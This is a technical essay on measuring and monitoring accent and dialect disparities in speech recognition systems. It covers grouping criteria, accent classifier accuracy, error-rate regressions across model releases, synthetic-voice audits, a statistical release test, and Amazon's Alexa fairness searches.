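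Suppose a new version of a speech recogniser wrongly transcribes "water" when the speaker replaces the "t" with a catch in the throat. Errors rise in Corrin, Dunmere and Elsby. An operator with two groups sees a large rise in one and a small rise in the other, because the second group averages Corrin's errors with those of two unaffected villages. If Corrin were its own group, the operator would see its rise clearly. The clustering also gave the word for a lane as much weight as the "t", although people may hardly ever say "ginnel" to a machine. Linguistic distance is therefore only a rough guide to which speech a recogniser will transcribe badly.

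Heeringa, in *Finding dialect areas by means of bootstrap clustering*, calls instability the weakness of cluster analysis, since small changes in the distances may strongly change the result. Bootstrap clustering reduces this problem by repeating the analysis on many random samples of the data and accepting only the groups that appear repeatedly.

### Listeners and situations

Perceptual dialectology studies where non-linguists think dialect boundaries lie. In a typical exercise, the researcher hands out a blank map and asks people to outline the areas where others speak differently. *The "Sprekend Nederland" project and its application to accent location* (van Leeuwen and Orr, 2016) describes a Dutch project that did something similar with a smartphone app. Participants placed their own accent on a map, then listened to recordings of other people and placed their accents too. The app had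 about 5,000 participants after two months.

Van Leeuwen and Orr propose describing an accent by a person's history of places instead of a single class. In slightly simplified notation,

L(x) = ∫ w(t) pₜ(x) dt,

where pₜ(x) describes where the person was living at time t, and w(t) is how readily people pick up an accent at that age. L(x) is then a map of influences. For somebody who has lived on both coasts of the United States it has two peaks. Averaging it into one point would put that person in the middle of the country, where they may never have lived. A single accent label forces a similar choice on anyone who has moved.

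Speakers also change how they talk between situations, which linguists call style shifting. In William Labov's work in New York in the 1960s, the same people pronounced the "r" in words like "car" more often when they read aloud than when they chatted. Markl and Lai list other influences, including the topic, how well two people know each other, and the other person's accent. Two recordings of the same person made on the same day can therefore have the same group label but different numbers of dialect features.

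People may also change their accents when they speak to machines. *Speaking of accent* (Prinos, Patwari and Power, 2024) describes how Halcyon Lawrence, a speaker of Caribbean English, had a navigation system that recognized her speech only when she imitated a white American accent. She would probably appear in the system's logs as a satisfied user who speaks American English.

### How speech researchers use "accent"

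Engineers who study accents rarely say what they mean by the word. Prinos and colleagues read 22 papers on speech recognition that seven leading journals and conferences published in 2022. None defined accent or dialect. Ten divided speakers by region or nationality, eight into native and non-native, four by first language and two by race, with some papers using more than one scheme. Prinos and colleagues identify three misconceptions:

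- **Some people have no accent.** Six papers described a group of speakers this way, for example by contrasting "accented" with "native" English.
- **One accent is the default.** Twenty papers treated one accent as the standard, and 17 of them left readers to work out which.
- **Only the speaker has an accent.** Thirteen papers never mentioned a listener. Just one gave any information about the accent background of people who had labelled its recordings.

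The unnamed default is a problem for monitoring because nobody can measure a gap again without knowing the comparison group. Ignoring the listener is arguably worse, because transcribers' mistakes with unfamiliar accents distort the scoring, and a model trained on their transcripts learns those mistakes. The 2020 audit of five commercial recognisers attributed the racial gap to a shortage of training speech from Black people. Prinos and colleagues object that more recordings may not help if the transcripts are poor, and they recommend matching transcribers to accents they know well.

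Twenty-two papers from one year is a small sample, but Markl and Lai found similar habits over a longer period. They examined 94 papers with the word "accented" from Interspeech, a large speech technology conference, between 2004 and 2022. In 28, the word referred to stress or pitch, as in an accented syllable. Of the other 66, 37 were mainly about second-language speakers, 15 about first-language speakers and 14 about either. Only 12 named the accent in the title. So "accented speech" in an engineering paper usually means second-language speech, and a group with that name could combine Finnish and Vietnamese learners of English.

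### Five ways to define a group

An operator who wants to track subgroups has to settle on some criterion, and each has its own blind spots.

| Criterion | What it captures | What it merges | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | How speakers see themselves, including mixtures | Different ways of speaking under one popular label | People copy the examples, skip the question or use a word loosely |
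| Birthplace or first language | Early influences on speech | Everyone from the same country or language | People move, and start English at different ages |
| Social category, such as race | Groups that face discrimination | Heavy and light users of a dialect | Members may not speak as the category suggests |
| Linguistic features | How someone spoke in one recording | Different varieties with similar feature counts | The recogniser may stumble on other features |
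| Judgement by a listener or classifier | How the speech sounds to someone else | Neighbouring accents | The accent is unfamiliar, or the recording short or noisy |

Self-descriptions usually need editing before anyone can compare groups. For *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus*, Sanabria, Bogoychev and colleagues (2023) recorded friends talking on video calls and asked them to describe their accents. A linguist then simplified the answers, changing "Scottish (Fife)" to "Scottish English", for example. When someone gave an answer like "fluent", the linguist chose a label based on the speaker's history. The researchers stress that the labels are not definitive and say that assigning them was difficult, but they needed the labels to find that all the recognisers they tested did worse on Indian, Jamaican and Nigerian English.

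Birthplace and first language are easier to collect. *Global Performance Disparities Between English-Language Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition* (DiChristofano, Shuster et al., 2022) used recordings of 2,713 people from 171 countries, all reading the same paragraph. On an error score from 0 to 1, recognisers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft averaged 0.14 lower for people whose first language was English. Among the ten largest language groups, Dutch and German speakers had the next lowest error, and Mandarin, Spanish and Russian speakers had the highest. But about three-quarters of the speakers lived or had lived in the United States. Two people born in Russia probably speak English very differently if one left at two and the other at forty. The paper's statistical model therefore also included the age at which each person began speaking English.

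Social categories can hide large differences in speech. In the 2020 audit, Black speakers from Rochester used few features of African American English and had far lower error rates than those from Princeville. Error rates can also differ by social group among speakers of one variety. Serditova and Tang (2026), in *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, ran a commercial recogniser on 83 speakers from the Newcastle area of England. It made more errors on men than on women, and more on the youngest and oldest speakers than on those in between. A monitor with a single "Newcastle" group would average over these differences.

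Counting linguistic features avoids the need to label people. *Biases and Speech-to-Text Efficacy for British English Varieties* (Hung, Cardoso and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's recogniser on ten men, two from each of five British varieties, performing the same scripted interview answers. Two phoneticians listened for 61 accent features. The paper's dialect density measure divides the number of features a speaker used by the number of chances to use them, whereas the 2020 audit divided by the number of words.

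| Variety | WER, speaker 1 | WER, speaker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Urban West Yorkshire | 9% | 10% |
| General Northern | 11% | 18% |
| Received Pronunciation | 16% | 18% |
| Estuary English | 22% | 12% |
| Multicultural London English | 15% | 31% |

The two speakers of Multicultural London English differ more in error rate than most of the varieties do. In that variety and in Estuary English, the speaker with more accent features had the higher error rate. But the West Yorkshire speakers had some of the highest feature counts and the lowest error rates. They also spoke the most slowly, and speed had the strongest effect of anything Hung and colleagues measured. With only ten speakers, these results show that one label can cover a twofold difference in error rate, but not how often this happens. Counting accent features also requires trained listeners, so it is unsuitable for routine checks on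 live traffic.

### How often accent classifiers are right

An operator could run an accent classifier on live recordings without asking users anything. Reid and Williams worry that police or call centres could use the same software just as easily to profile people. The software is also often not accurate enough for monitoring.

*Voxlect* (Feng, Huang et al., 2025) trained classifiers on speech in 11 language groups. Its best English model, which chose among labels such as Scottish, Slavic and South Asian, was right on 83.0% of test clips. *AccentCL* (Tseng, Quamer et al., 2026) compared that model with its own classifier and an older one from *CommonAccent* (2023), which was trained on Common Voice's accent labels. Each had to sort English speech into five regions: North America, the British Isles, Australasia, South Asia and Southeast Asia. AccentCL's classifier was right 76.0% of the time,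 Voxlect's 64.8% and CommonAccent's 56.0%. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because AccentCL counted any answer outside the five regions as an error.

Accuracy was higher on two collections that none of the three classifiers had been trained on, at 89.7%, 83.8% and 79.0%. These figures somewhat overstate performance across regions, because larger regions count for more. When every region counted equally, the best result fell from 89.7% to 79.6%.

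All these percentages measure agreement with labels that often come from speakers' own reports, so a classifier can be counted as wrong when the label is the mistake. Tseng and colleagues also object to labels that follow national borders, because Southern and Northeastern American accents often differ more than American and Canadian ones do. Their five regions don't separate the United States from Canada, but they also group the American South with the Northeast. *Quantifying Speaker Embedding Phonological Rule Interactions in Accented Speech Synthesis* (2026) uses an even coarser classifier, with one class for North America, one for the British Isles and one for English with any other language background.

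In Feng and colleagues' tests, the classifier mostly confused neighbouring varieties. A dialectologist would expect this, because neighbouring varieties on a continuum have no border between them for the classifier to learn. Its most common mistake in Mandarin, at 21.3%, was between the Zhongyuan and Ji-Lu varieties, whose regions adjoin.

Recording conditions cause a different kind of error. Van Leeuwen and Orr cite an experiment in which researchers perfectly sorted recordings by regional accent using only one second of silence from each. The software had learned to tell the microphones or rooms apart. Short clips are also a problem because they contain too little speech to classify reliably. Feng and colleagues left out clips under three seconds for this reason, but many voice assistant commands are that short.

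Misclassification makes a real problem look smaller. In the earlier invented example, a group speaks 2% of the words, and its WER doubles from 10% to 20% while everyone else's stays at 6%. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80% of the group's speech but also assigns 5% of everyone else's speech to the group. Because the group is so small, only about a quarter of the speech with its label comes from its members. The measured WER for that label rises from 7.0% to 9.4%, or about 2.5 points, when the group's actual WER has risen by ten.

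The labels may still be good enough to rank groups. Feng and colleagues compared recognition errors by true and by predicted variety in Mandarin and German and found similar patterns. Standard Mandarin had the lowest error rate and Southwestern Mandarin the highest with either set of labels. But they kept only clips for which the classifier's predicted label had a probability above 0.7. That filter may remove the speakers who are hardest to classify, and a recogniser may also make more errors on those speakers.

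Some systems score the strength of an accent instead of naming it. *Advanced accent/dialect identification and accentedness assessment with multi-embedding models* (Ghorbani and Hansen, 2023) tested two such scores on non-native speakers: a classifier's confidence that a clip was American English, and the error rate of a recogniser trained only on American speech. In absolute value, the classifier's score correlated with listeners' ratings at 0.68 and the recogniser's at 0.78. The recogniser's score matched listeners better, but a monitor should avoid it because grouping by a recogniser's errors guarantees a gap between the groups, from which an operator can learn little about accents.

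### The case for broad categories

Despite these problems, an operator should keep categories such as race and nationality alongside fine-grained clusters of voices, partly for legal reasons. The US Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination by national origin, as DiChristofano and colleagues note, but doesn't mention individual features of pronunciation. Its protection for accents is limited. An employer may lawfully dismiss someone whose accent seriously interferes with the job, as Prinos and colleagues point out. But if customers complain that a service fails people from Mexico, the operator needs error rates for that group, which clusters of voices don't provide.

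Outsiders also need categories they can recognise. Journalists and customers understood the 2020 audit because it compared Black and white speakers, and other researchers could repeat the comparison on different recordings. An operator that defines its own clusters can redraw them whenever the results look bad.

Finer accent categories require more speakers. At 35 speakers per group, an audit of Tseng and colleagues' five regions needs 175 people, while one covering all 164 accents in Common Voice needs 5,740. Finer categories also produce more false alarms. An operator who tests 164 groups separately, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each test, should expect about eight alarms even when nothing is wrong.

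Operators can merge detailed records into broad groups later, but they can't split a broad group if they never collected the details. In a targeted audit, where participants have consented, it makes sense to ask where they have lived, which languages they grew up with and how they describe their own speech. The operator can then report results by broad category and check how much error rates vary between speakers within each one. If a category has a moderate average error rate but includes a few speakers with very high rates, the details may reveal what those speakers have in common.

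## Sixteen speech models released from 2021 to 2025

An operator can use a fixed set of recordings, like the one from the 2020 audit, to check whether a new speech recogniser has a higher word error rate (WER) for any group. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) did this for 16 models, from Mozilla's DeepSpeech of October 2021 to Meta's Omnilingual of November 2025, using eight datasets of accented English that none of the developers had used in their own evaluations.

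The eight datasets come from four collections. In the Speech Accent Archive, everyone reads the same paragraph. L2-Arctic has 24 second-language speakers, OpenSLR83 has British and Irish accents, and ALLSSTAR has students at Northwestern University whose first languages include Vietnamese, Cantonese and Nkore, a Ugandan language. Each dataset also has speakers of a standard variety, Mainstream US English in seven and Standard Southern British English in the eighth.

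For each dataset, Metzger and colleagues averaged each variety's WER over the 16 models, picked the variety with the highest average, and defined the gap as that variety's WER minus the standard variety's. The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English against Southern British, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented against American readers of *The Little Prince*. Because each gap uses the worst of up to 22 varieties, these figures describe the hardest-hit groups rather than typical ones.

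They then checked whether later models had smaller gaps. The correlation between release order and gap was significantly negative in only two of the eight datasets, OpenSLR83 (−0.75) and the scripted part of L2-Arctic (−0.60). In OpenSLR83, the gap grew again over the last few releases, and Omnilingual's gap was back at the four-year average of 9.2 points. With only 16 models, a correlation must have a magnitude of about 0.5 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate decline in the other six datasets.

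### Losses from one model to a later one

Metzger and colleagues measured setbacks by what they call the mean degradation, which is the average increase in WER across all pairs of models in which the later one had a higher WER. If three models in order of release had WERs of 20%, 12% and 18%, only the second and third would form such a pair, and the mean degradation would be 6 percentage points.

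The hardest-hit variety had a higher mean degradation than the standard variety in all eight datasets, and the difference was significant in six. On one list of short sentences, mean degradation was 14.1 points for Nkore-accented speakers and 2.7 for Americans. Part of this difference arises because the groups' error rates already differed. If a new model doubled every group's error rate, a rate of 3% would rise by 3 points and a rate of 15% would rise by 15. Mean degradation also does not account for how often setbacks happen.

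The largest loss was 65 points, for Nkore-accented speakers, in moving from Whisper large-v2 to Meta's MMS. Meta built MMS to transcribe more than 1,000 languages and acknowledged that Whisper beat it on some English benchmarks, so an English-only service would have had little reason to switch. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen is a more realistic upgrade, since it led a public leaderboard with an error rate of about 5%. On two of the ALLSSTAR datasets, however, it was 6.7 and 10.1 points worse than earlier versions of Whisper for the affected accents. In one example from Metzger and colleagues, Whisper correctly wrote "the salt shaker is empty" and Canary-Qwen wrote "the sword sheikah is empty".

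Omnilingual's 15-point loss on unscripted Korean-accented speech deserves less weight because the dataset has only 22 recordings of second-language speakers, and the American comparison is a single recording of one of the researchers.

Metzger and colleagues think developers miss such losses because of gaps in their benchmarks. Benchmarks work like regression tests in software, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. Only 12 of 61 benchmark evaluations in the developers' technical reports considered accent diversity at all, while all the developers tested on Mainstream US English.

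### Successive versions of one model

Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that the 16 models come from eight organisations with different training data and aims. The results are therefore more relevant to an operator that changes supplier than to one that installs its current supplier's next version.

Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026), in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, give results for successive versions. They recorded 129 hours of role-played customer calls by 156 people with 14 English accents, and tested a dozen open models on them. From Whisper large-v2 to large-v3, the average WER fell by a point:

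| Accent | Whisper large-v2 | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 33.0% | 11.9% |
| General American | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| British | 14.2% | 16.6% |
| South African | 16.2% | 19.1% |
| Mexican | 14.3% | 18.4% |
| Average of all 14 | 16.0% | 15.0% |

Seven of the 14 accents got worse. The average improved only because of Indian-accented speech, and across the other 13 accents it worsened by about 0.6 points. However, the result for each accent is uncertain because each has only 10 to 16 speakers.

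The results also depend on how the software cuts a long call into pieces. For the table, an automatic tool cut the calls at pauses. When people marked the cuts by hand, Whisper's average fell much further, from 18.5% to 10.7%, so some of the losses in the table may be due to the cutting. NVIDIA's Parakeet improved slightly from version 2 to version 3 with the automatic tool (9.6% to 9.2%) but got worse with fixed one-minute pieces (9.4% to 12.1%). Cutting can also affect some accents more than others. In *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), a test of British accents, one model that processed audio in chunks had a WER of 22.2% on Scottish speech, 9.4 points above its best accent group. An operator should therefore test a new version with the same settings as the live service.

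Commercial services also change, sometimes without any action by the customer. *Did the Model Change?* (2021) tested 36 combinations of a commercial service and a dataset, then retested them a year later. Accuracy had changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of them. *HAPI* (2022) followed services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others from 2020 to 2022 and found shifts in over 60% of 63 combinations. Differences between subgroups stayed consistent over those two years. This is some evidence that a single supplier's updates are less erratic than the sequence of 16 models, although *HAPI* covers many tasks besides speech.

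### Whisper on Indian-accented speech

A model can also get worse for one group by inventing text. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tests whether recognisers built on large language models, which learn mostly from standard written English, treat groups less equally than older designs. It compares nine open models on about 43,000 recordings from Common Voice and Meta's Fair-Speech, and finds no sign that the newer designs widened racial gaps. Black speakers had the highest WER of any ethnic group with all nine models.

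The surprise was in three sizes of Whisper. The insertion rate in this table is the number of words the model added, divided by the number of words in the reference transcripts:

| Model | WER, all of Common Voice | WER, Indian accent | Insertion rate, Indian accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 16.6% | 17.6% | 3.22% |
| Whisper medium | 12.6% | 13.2% | 1.53% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 11.0% | 19.0% | 9.62% |

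Moving from medium to large-v3 would have improved the overall WER but raised the WER for Indian-accented speakers by almost six points. Large-v3's insertion rate was below 1% for American and Canadian speakers, and no model built on a large language model had an insertion rate above 3.1% on the Indian-accented recordings.

Many of the insertions were hallucinations, meaning text with no basis in the audio. Some repeated a phrase until the model stopped, as in "the 1st day of the 1st day of". Others were fluent but wrong, as when a speaker read a sentence about growing sea monkeys and Whisper wrote "go and see what happens". Fluent hallucinations are worse for an operator because someone reading only the transcript would not suspect them. Software can detect some hallucinations without a reference transcript.

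The evidence that large-v3 does poorly on Indian accents in general is weaker than it looks in the table. The model added 495 words over 511 recordings, and one loop can add hundreds. Ginjala and colleagues' 95% interval for its WER on this group runs from 9.5% to 43.5%, which includes Whisper medium's 13.2%. The lower end is about what the WER would be with almost no insertions, so a few recordings probably account for most of the added words. In Beck and colleagues' customer calls, large-v3's results on Indian-accented speech were among its best.

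A few runaway transcripts still matter to the people who receive them. Since they make a group's average WER fluctuate, an operator should count them separately, for example as the share of recordings in which the model inserted more than five words.

### Ratios and differences

Ginjala and colleagues compare groups with a ratio, the highest group WER divided by the lowest. Subtracting the lowest from the highest can rank the same models in the opposite order, as it does for three of their models on Fair-Speech:

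| Model | Highest group WER | Lowest group WER | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 41.6% | 26.3% | 1.58 | 15.3 points |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.1% | 5.3% | 2.28 | 6.8 points |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 3.03 | 5.7 points |

Black speakers have the highest WER in every row. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B makes fewer errors on their speech than any of the other eight models and has the smallest difference between groups. Its ratio looks bad because its WER for white speakers is so low. The old wav2vec 2.0 has the best ratio because its WER is high for every group.

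The ratio between groups' WERs rises when every group's WER falls by the same number of points, even though the difference stays the same. If every WER falls by the same proportion, the difference shrinks and the ratio doesn't change. The trend in a disparity can therefore depend on which measure is used. Roll and Graham, in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested ten models on more than 300 varieties of English and found that the relative disparity for second-language speakers grew as models became larger and better at native English. Relative disparity can grow even while recognition for second-language speakers improves every year.

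Neither number is a safe basis for approving an update. Suppose one group's WER falls from 12% to 10% and everyone else's falls from 6% to 4%. A rule that blocks any update that raises the ratio would reject this one, although it lowers both WERs by two percentage points. The same rule would approve an update that doubled the WERs from 12% and 6% to 24% and 12%. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting each group's WER alongside the relative measure. For a release decision, the change in each group's WER should come first.

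### Scripted recordings

Most of these test sets, including seven of Metzger and colleagues' eight, consist of people reading aloud because such recordings are cheaper to transcribe. The script serves as the reference transcript, and a checker only has to confirm that the person read it correctly. Beck and colleagues needed 85 annotators and several rounds of review to transcribe their unscripted calls. They then selected the 10% of segments where a speech recogniser's output differed from the transcript with the highest confidence, and annotators found minor mistakes in about 40% of those.

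People reading aloud rarely restart a sentence, repeat themselves or trail off, so a scripted test includes little of what makes conversation hard to transcribe. In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), recognisers did considerably worse on African-accented conversation than on read speech, and the drop was larger than the drop on comparable Western recordings.

Beck and colleagues also warn that a recogniser may have been trained on the text of the test sentences. Common Voice takes many of its sentences from Wikipedia, which is also standard training material for language models. A model that has memorised a sentence can fill in words it could not recognise from the audio, and this hides its difficulty with the accent.

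*Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) measured a related effect in a recogniser that was trained further on impaired speech and tested on new speakers. The recogniser got 2.6% of characters wrong in sentences that other people had read in the training data, and 6.4% wrong in new sentences. The original model had done worse on the familiar sentences than on the new ones, so the familiar ones were not easier. If an operator's test sentences appear in the training data, its test will show improvements that live users don't get.

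### Synthetic accents

Speech synthesis removes the need for speakers altogether. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash to speak 120 texts in 24 synthetic voices, which combined two genders, three age bands and four accents. Every voice spoke the same words, with no difference in recording equipment to confuse the comparison. They played the audio to two closed voice models, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live, and asked a comprehension question about each text. Each model answered 11,520 times, with this accuracy:

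| Synthetic accent | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

The gaps of 5.7 and 4.8 points are very unlikely to be due to chance, according to a test that shuffled whole voices between accents. Comprehension questions also work for voice models that reply in speech and may never show a transcript. They are imprecise, though, because a model can mishear several words and still answer correctly.

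It is less clear whether these figures apply to real Mandarin speakers of English. There are only six voices per accent, all from one synthesiser. If its Mandarin-accented speech is indistinct, accuracy will fall for a reason unrelated to real Mandarin speakers. Shamsaie and Modarressi note that the gap in OpenAI's model can't come from Google's model responding oddly to Google's synthetic voices. But an indistinct accent would affect both models, since they were given the same audio.

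Their quality control may have made the accents too easy to recognise. They ran each clip through a transcription check and regenerated the 3.1% in which more than 5% of words were wrong. This catches faulty audio, but it also removes accents strong enough to cause recognition errors, which are the most important ones to include in an audit.

The best evidence for testing with synthetic voices is that, across ten open models and four groups, disparities on synthetic voices correlated at 0.86 with disparities on real recordings. That comparison did not include the two closed models. Synthetic accents also tend to be narrow. *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns that simplified accents may miss the variety among real speakers, and *It's not a representation of me* (2025), a study of commercial synthetic voices, points out that one accent label often covers many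 regional accents.

Operators can use synthetic voices as an inexpensive early warning. If a new version of a model does worse than the old one on a synthetic accent, the operator has good reason to test it with real speakers. Real speakers may still have trouble with the new version even if it does as well as the old one on synthetic voices.

### A release test

An operator could combine these lessons in a test that it runs before each release:

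1. **Assemble a fixed panel.** For each group, record enough speakers (about 35 is a reasonable start), with some conversation as well as scripted commands. Keep the recordings and sentences out of training.
2. **Set limits in advance.** Decide how far each group's WER may rise, and how many runaway transcripts are acceptable.
3. **Run both versions on the same recordings**, with the live service's settings.
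4. **Compare them group by group**, and listen to the recordings that got worse.

For the comparison, Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, use

change in WER = Σ (new errors − old errors) / Σ words,

where both sums run over the group's recordings. To find the margin of error, a program draws speakers at random from the panel, with repeats allowed, takes all of each chosen speaker's recordings and recalculates the change. It does this perhaps 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In Liu and Peng's most strongly correlated simulation, intervals from drawing single recordings instead contained the true change only 41% of the time, compared with 96% for intervals from whole blocks of related recordings.

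Using the same speakers for both versions makes the test far more sensitive. Let σ again be the standard deviation of WER between speakers, and r the correlation between a speaker's WER under the old version and under the new one. The standard deviation of a speaker's change is then

σ √(2(1 − r)).

With σ at 15 points and r at 0.95, the per-speaker difference between versions has a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so testing both versions on the same 35 speakers gives a margin of error of about 1.6 points. If the operator tested each version on a different set of 35 speakers, the margin would be about 7 points.

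Here are invented results for three groups of 35 speakers, with a limit of 2 points on any rise:

| Group | Old WER | New WER | Change | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 5% | −1 | −2.6 to 0.6 | Release |
| B | 12% | 13% | +1 | −0.6 to 2.6 | Test more speakers |
| C | 15% | 19% | +4 | 2.4 to 5.6 | Do not release |

A rule that blocks a release only when a group is significantly worse would allow this one despite Group B's results. The smaller a group's panel, the more damage such a rule would allow. Requiring the whole interval to lie below the limit is safer, because a lack of evidence then delays the release.

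A group's WER can also stay level while individual results change a lot. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In speech, this could be a recording that only the old version transcribed without error. If the flips in one group share a sound or a type of phrase, the operator has found a problem to fix and perhaps a subgroup that nobody had identified.

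Predicting flips on live traffic without transcripts would be cheaper. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tried this for text models, using the new model's confidence and several measures of disagreement between the two versions. Some signals helped, but the best one depended on the task and the pair of models, so an operator would need labelled examples to choose one.

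The panel will need new recordings as products and users change. An operator that can still run the old version can add them at any time, because the comparison only requires running both versions on the same audio. A customer of a commercial service usually can't run the old version once the supplier has replaced it. The customer should therefore run the panel on a regular schedule and save every output for comparison after an unannounced update.

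## Amazon's Alexa: confidence scores, postcodes and voice clusters

A fixed panel of test speakers can only reveal problems in groups that somebody thought to recruit. An operator can also search its own traffic for groups that its recogniser serves badly, as Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) did for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, in *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*. They had millions of hours of recordings without users' identities, far too many to transcribe, so they used the recogniser's confidence scores to pick out groups that might have a problem. They then checked the selected groups on a much smaller set of transcribed recordings.

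### Searching by ZIP code

The first search used US postcodes, or ZIP codes:

1. Estimate each device's ZIP code from its location, and look up the area's population in the census.
2. Take one census category at a time. Put every ZIP code where at least 75% of residents belong to that category into one group, and all other ZIP codes into another.
3. Compare the two groups' average confidence, and keep the category with the largest difference.
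4. Split the transcribed recordings in the same way and compare word error rates (WERs).

The category they settled on covered 431 of 41,696 ZIP codes, and average confidence there was 11.7% below the overall average. People in those areas asked for much the same things as everyone else, so different requests did not explain the low confidence. The transcripts confirmed the problem. Dheram and colleagues report it as a relative gap,

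gap = (WER of the failing group − WER of the rest) / WER of the rest,

which came to 41.7%. They give no absolute error rates, so this could mean 7.1% against 5%, or 28% against 20%.

They don't name the census category either, so nobody outside Amazon can repeat the comparison. Because they picked the category with the lowest confidence out of several, the gap is probably larger than for a typical category. The failing group is also small, with 0.8% of the data and two hours of transcribed recordings, against 31 hours for the rest. On a second Amazon recogniser, the gap between the same groups of ZIP codes was 56.3%.

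### Searching by voice

The second search grouped people by how they sound rather than by where they live. It used speaker embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from recordings. Engineers train the network to produce similar numbers for recordings of the same person and dissimilar numbers for recordings of different people. People with similar voices then tend to have similar embeddings too.

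1. Compute an embedding from the wake word, such as "Alexa", at the start of each request, and combine the embeddings for each speaker.
2. Sort the speakers into 50 clusters.
3. Rank the clusters by the recogniser's average confidence.
4. Treat the lowest tenth, five clusters, as the failing group.

For the second step they used k-means, a standard clustering method. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each speaker to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its speakers, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to make

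Σ ‖xᵢ − c(i)‖²

as small as possible, where xᵢ is speaker i's embedding and c(i) is the centre of that speaker's cluster. K-means returns however many clusters the user asks for. Dheram and colleagues tried several numbers and judged 50 to be enough.

The embeddings come only from the wake word, so what people ask for can't affect the clusters. But "Alexa" contains few of the sounds that distinguish accents. For example, it has no "r" to drop and neither of the vowels in "cot" and "caught".

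| | ZIP codes | Voice clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Failing group | 431 of 41,696 ZIP codes | 5 of 50 clusters |
| Share of the data | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| Relative WER gap | 41.7% | 65.0% |

The two gaps come from different datasets. Dheram and colleagues say the datasets are similar, and conclude that voice clustering works better because it found a larger gap in a larger group. However, the group's 10% share mostly reflects their decision to take a tenth of the clusters. Taking the worst five of 50 clusters will also produce a gap in almost any recogniser. If the clusters' WERs followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of only 10% of the average, the worst tenth would still have a WER about 20% above the rest, although the 65% gap is well beyond that.

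The size of a failing group strongly affects how much fixing it would improve the service overall. If Amazon lowered the failing ZIP codes' WER to everyone else's level, overall WER would fall by about 0.3% in relative terms. Doing the same for the failing clusters would reduce it by about 6%.

### Groups that both searches can miss

Both searches start from confidence, so they can miss a group whose speech the recogniser often gets wrong with high confidence. Suppose cluster A has an average confidence of 0.90 and a WER of 6%, cluster B has 0.88 and 18%, and cluster C has 0.72 and 14%. Ranking by confidence picks out C, although B has the highest WER. B's errors then raise the WER of "the rest", which makes C's gap look smaller. An operator can check for such groups by transcribing some recordings from every cluster, including high-confidence ones.

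Before measuring WER, Dheram and colleagues removed the 3.9% of recordings with the lowest confidence, because these were typically noise. Removing noise such as a background television is reasonable, but speech that the recogniser can't handle at all may also get very low confidence. If the failing group had more recordings of this kind, the filter removed some of its worst failures and made the gap look smaller. The operator could check this by having people listen to a sample of the discarded recordings from each group.

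Some failures leave no recording to search. When a device doesn't detect that someone has said "Alexa", it doesn't send their request, and people who have given up on the assistant no longer make requests.

The clusters also come with no description of the speakers in them. Dheram and colleagues had not analysed who was in the five failing clusters, although they suggest measuring pitch, speaking rate and rhythm. They see an advantage in clusters without predefined labels, because the method can find problems that don't follow any census category. But the operator needs some description before it can recruit test speakers or explain the problem. A failing cluster could consist of children, people with a particular accent, or people whose devices are in echoing kitchens, and each would need a different remedy.

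### From an area to a person

The failing ZIP codes have a clearer description, but a less accurate one than it seems. Dheram and colleagues discovered this when they tried to narrow the gap. Raising the failing ZIP codes' share of the training data from 0.8% to 9% cut the group's WER by 5%. Telling the recogniser which group each recording came from cut it by 10%. Doing both cut it by only 9%, which surprised them. (Each remedy also raised everyone else's WER by 1.6%, which narrows a relative gap without helping anyone.)

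The researchers suspected that many people in the failing ZIP codes did not have the speech patterns that the recogniser handled poorly. To test this, they trained a classifier to predict the group from the audio alone. It assigned only 40% of the extra training recordings from those ZIP codes to the failing group. Assignment required a confidence of at least 75%, so the other 60% may include some uncertain cases. Still, the result suggests that where someone lives is a poor predictor of how they speak.

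An invented example shows how this affects a measured gap. A service has 1,000 users in ZIP codes where 80% of people belong to a group, and 99,000 in ZIP codes where 10% do. All users speak the same number of words. In the first of two cases, members in the 80% ZIP codes use more of the group's dialect and have a higher WER than members elsewhere. In the second, members speak the same way everywhere.

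| | Dialect varies by area | Same dialect everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Members' WER in the 80% areas | 20% | 12% |
| Members' WER in the 10% areas | 12% | 12% |
| Everyone else's WER | 8% | 8% |
| True gap between members and others | 4.6 points | 4.0 points |
| Gap between the two kinds of area | 9.2 points | 2.8 points |

Comparing areas doubles the gap in the first case and shrinks it by almost a third in the second. The operator can't tell which case applies without knowing who the members are. Only 800 of the 10,700 members live in the 80% areas, so the comparison puts more than nine in ten members in the wrong group.

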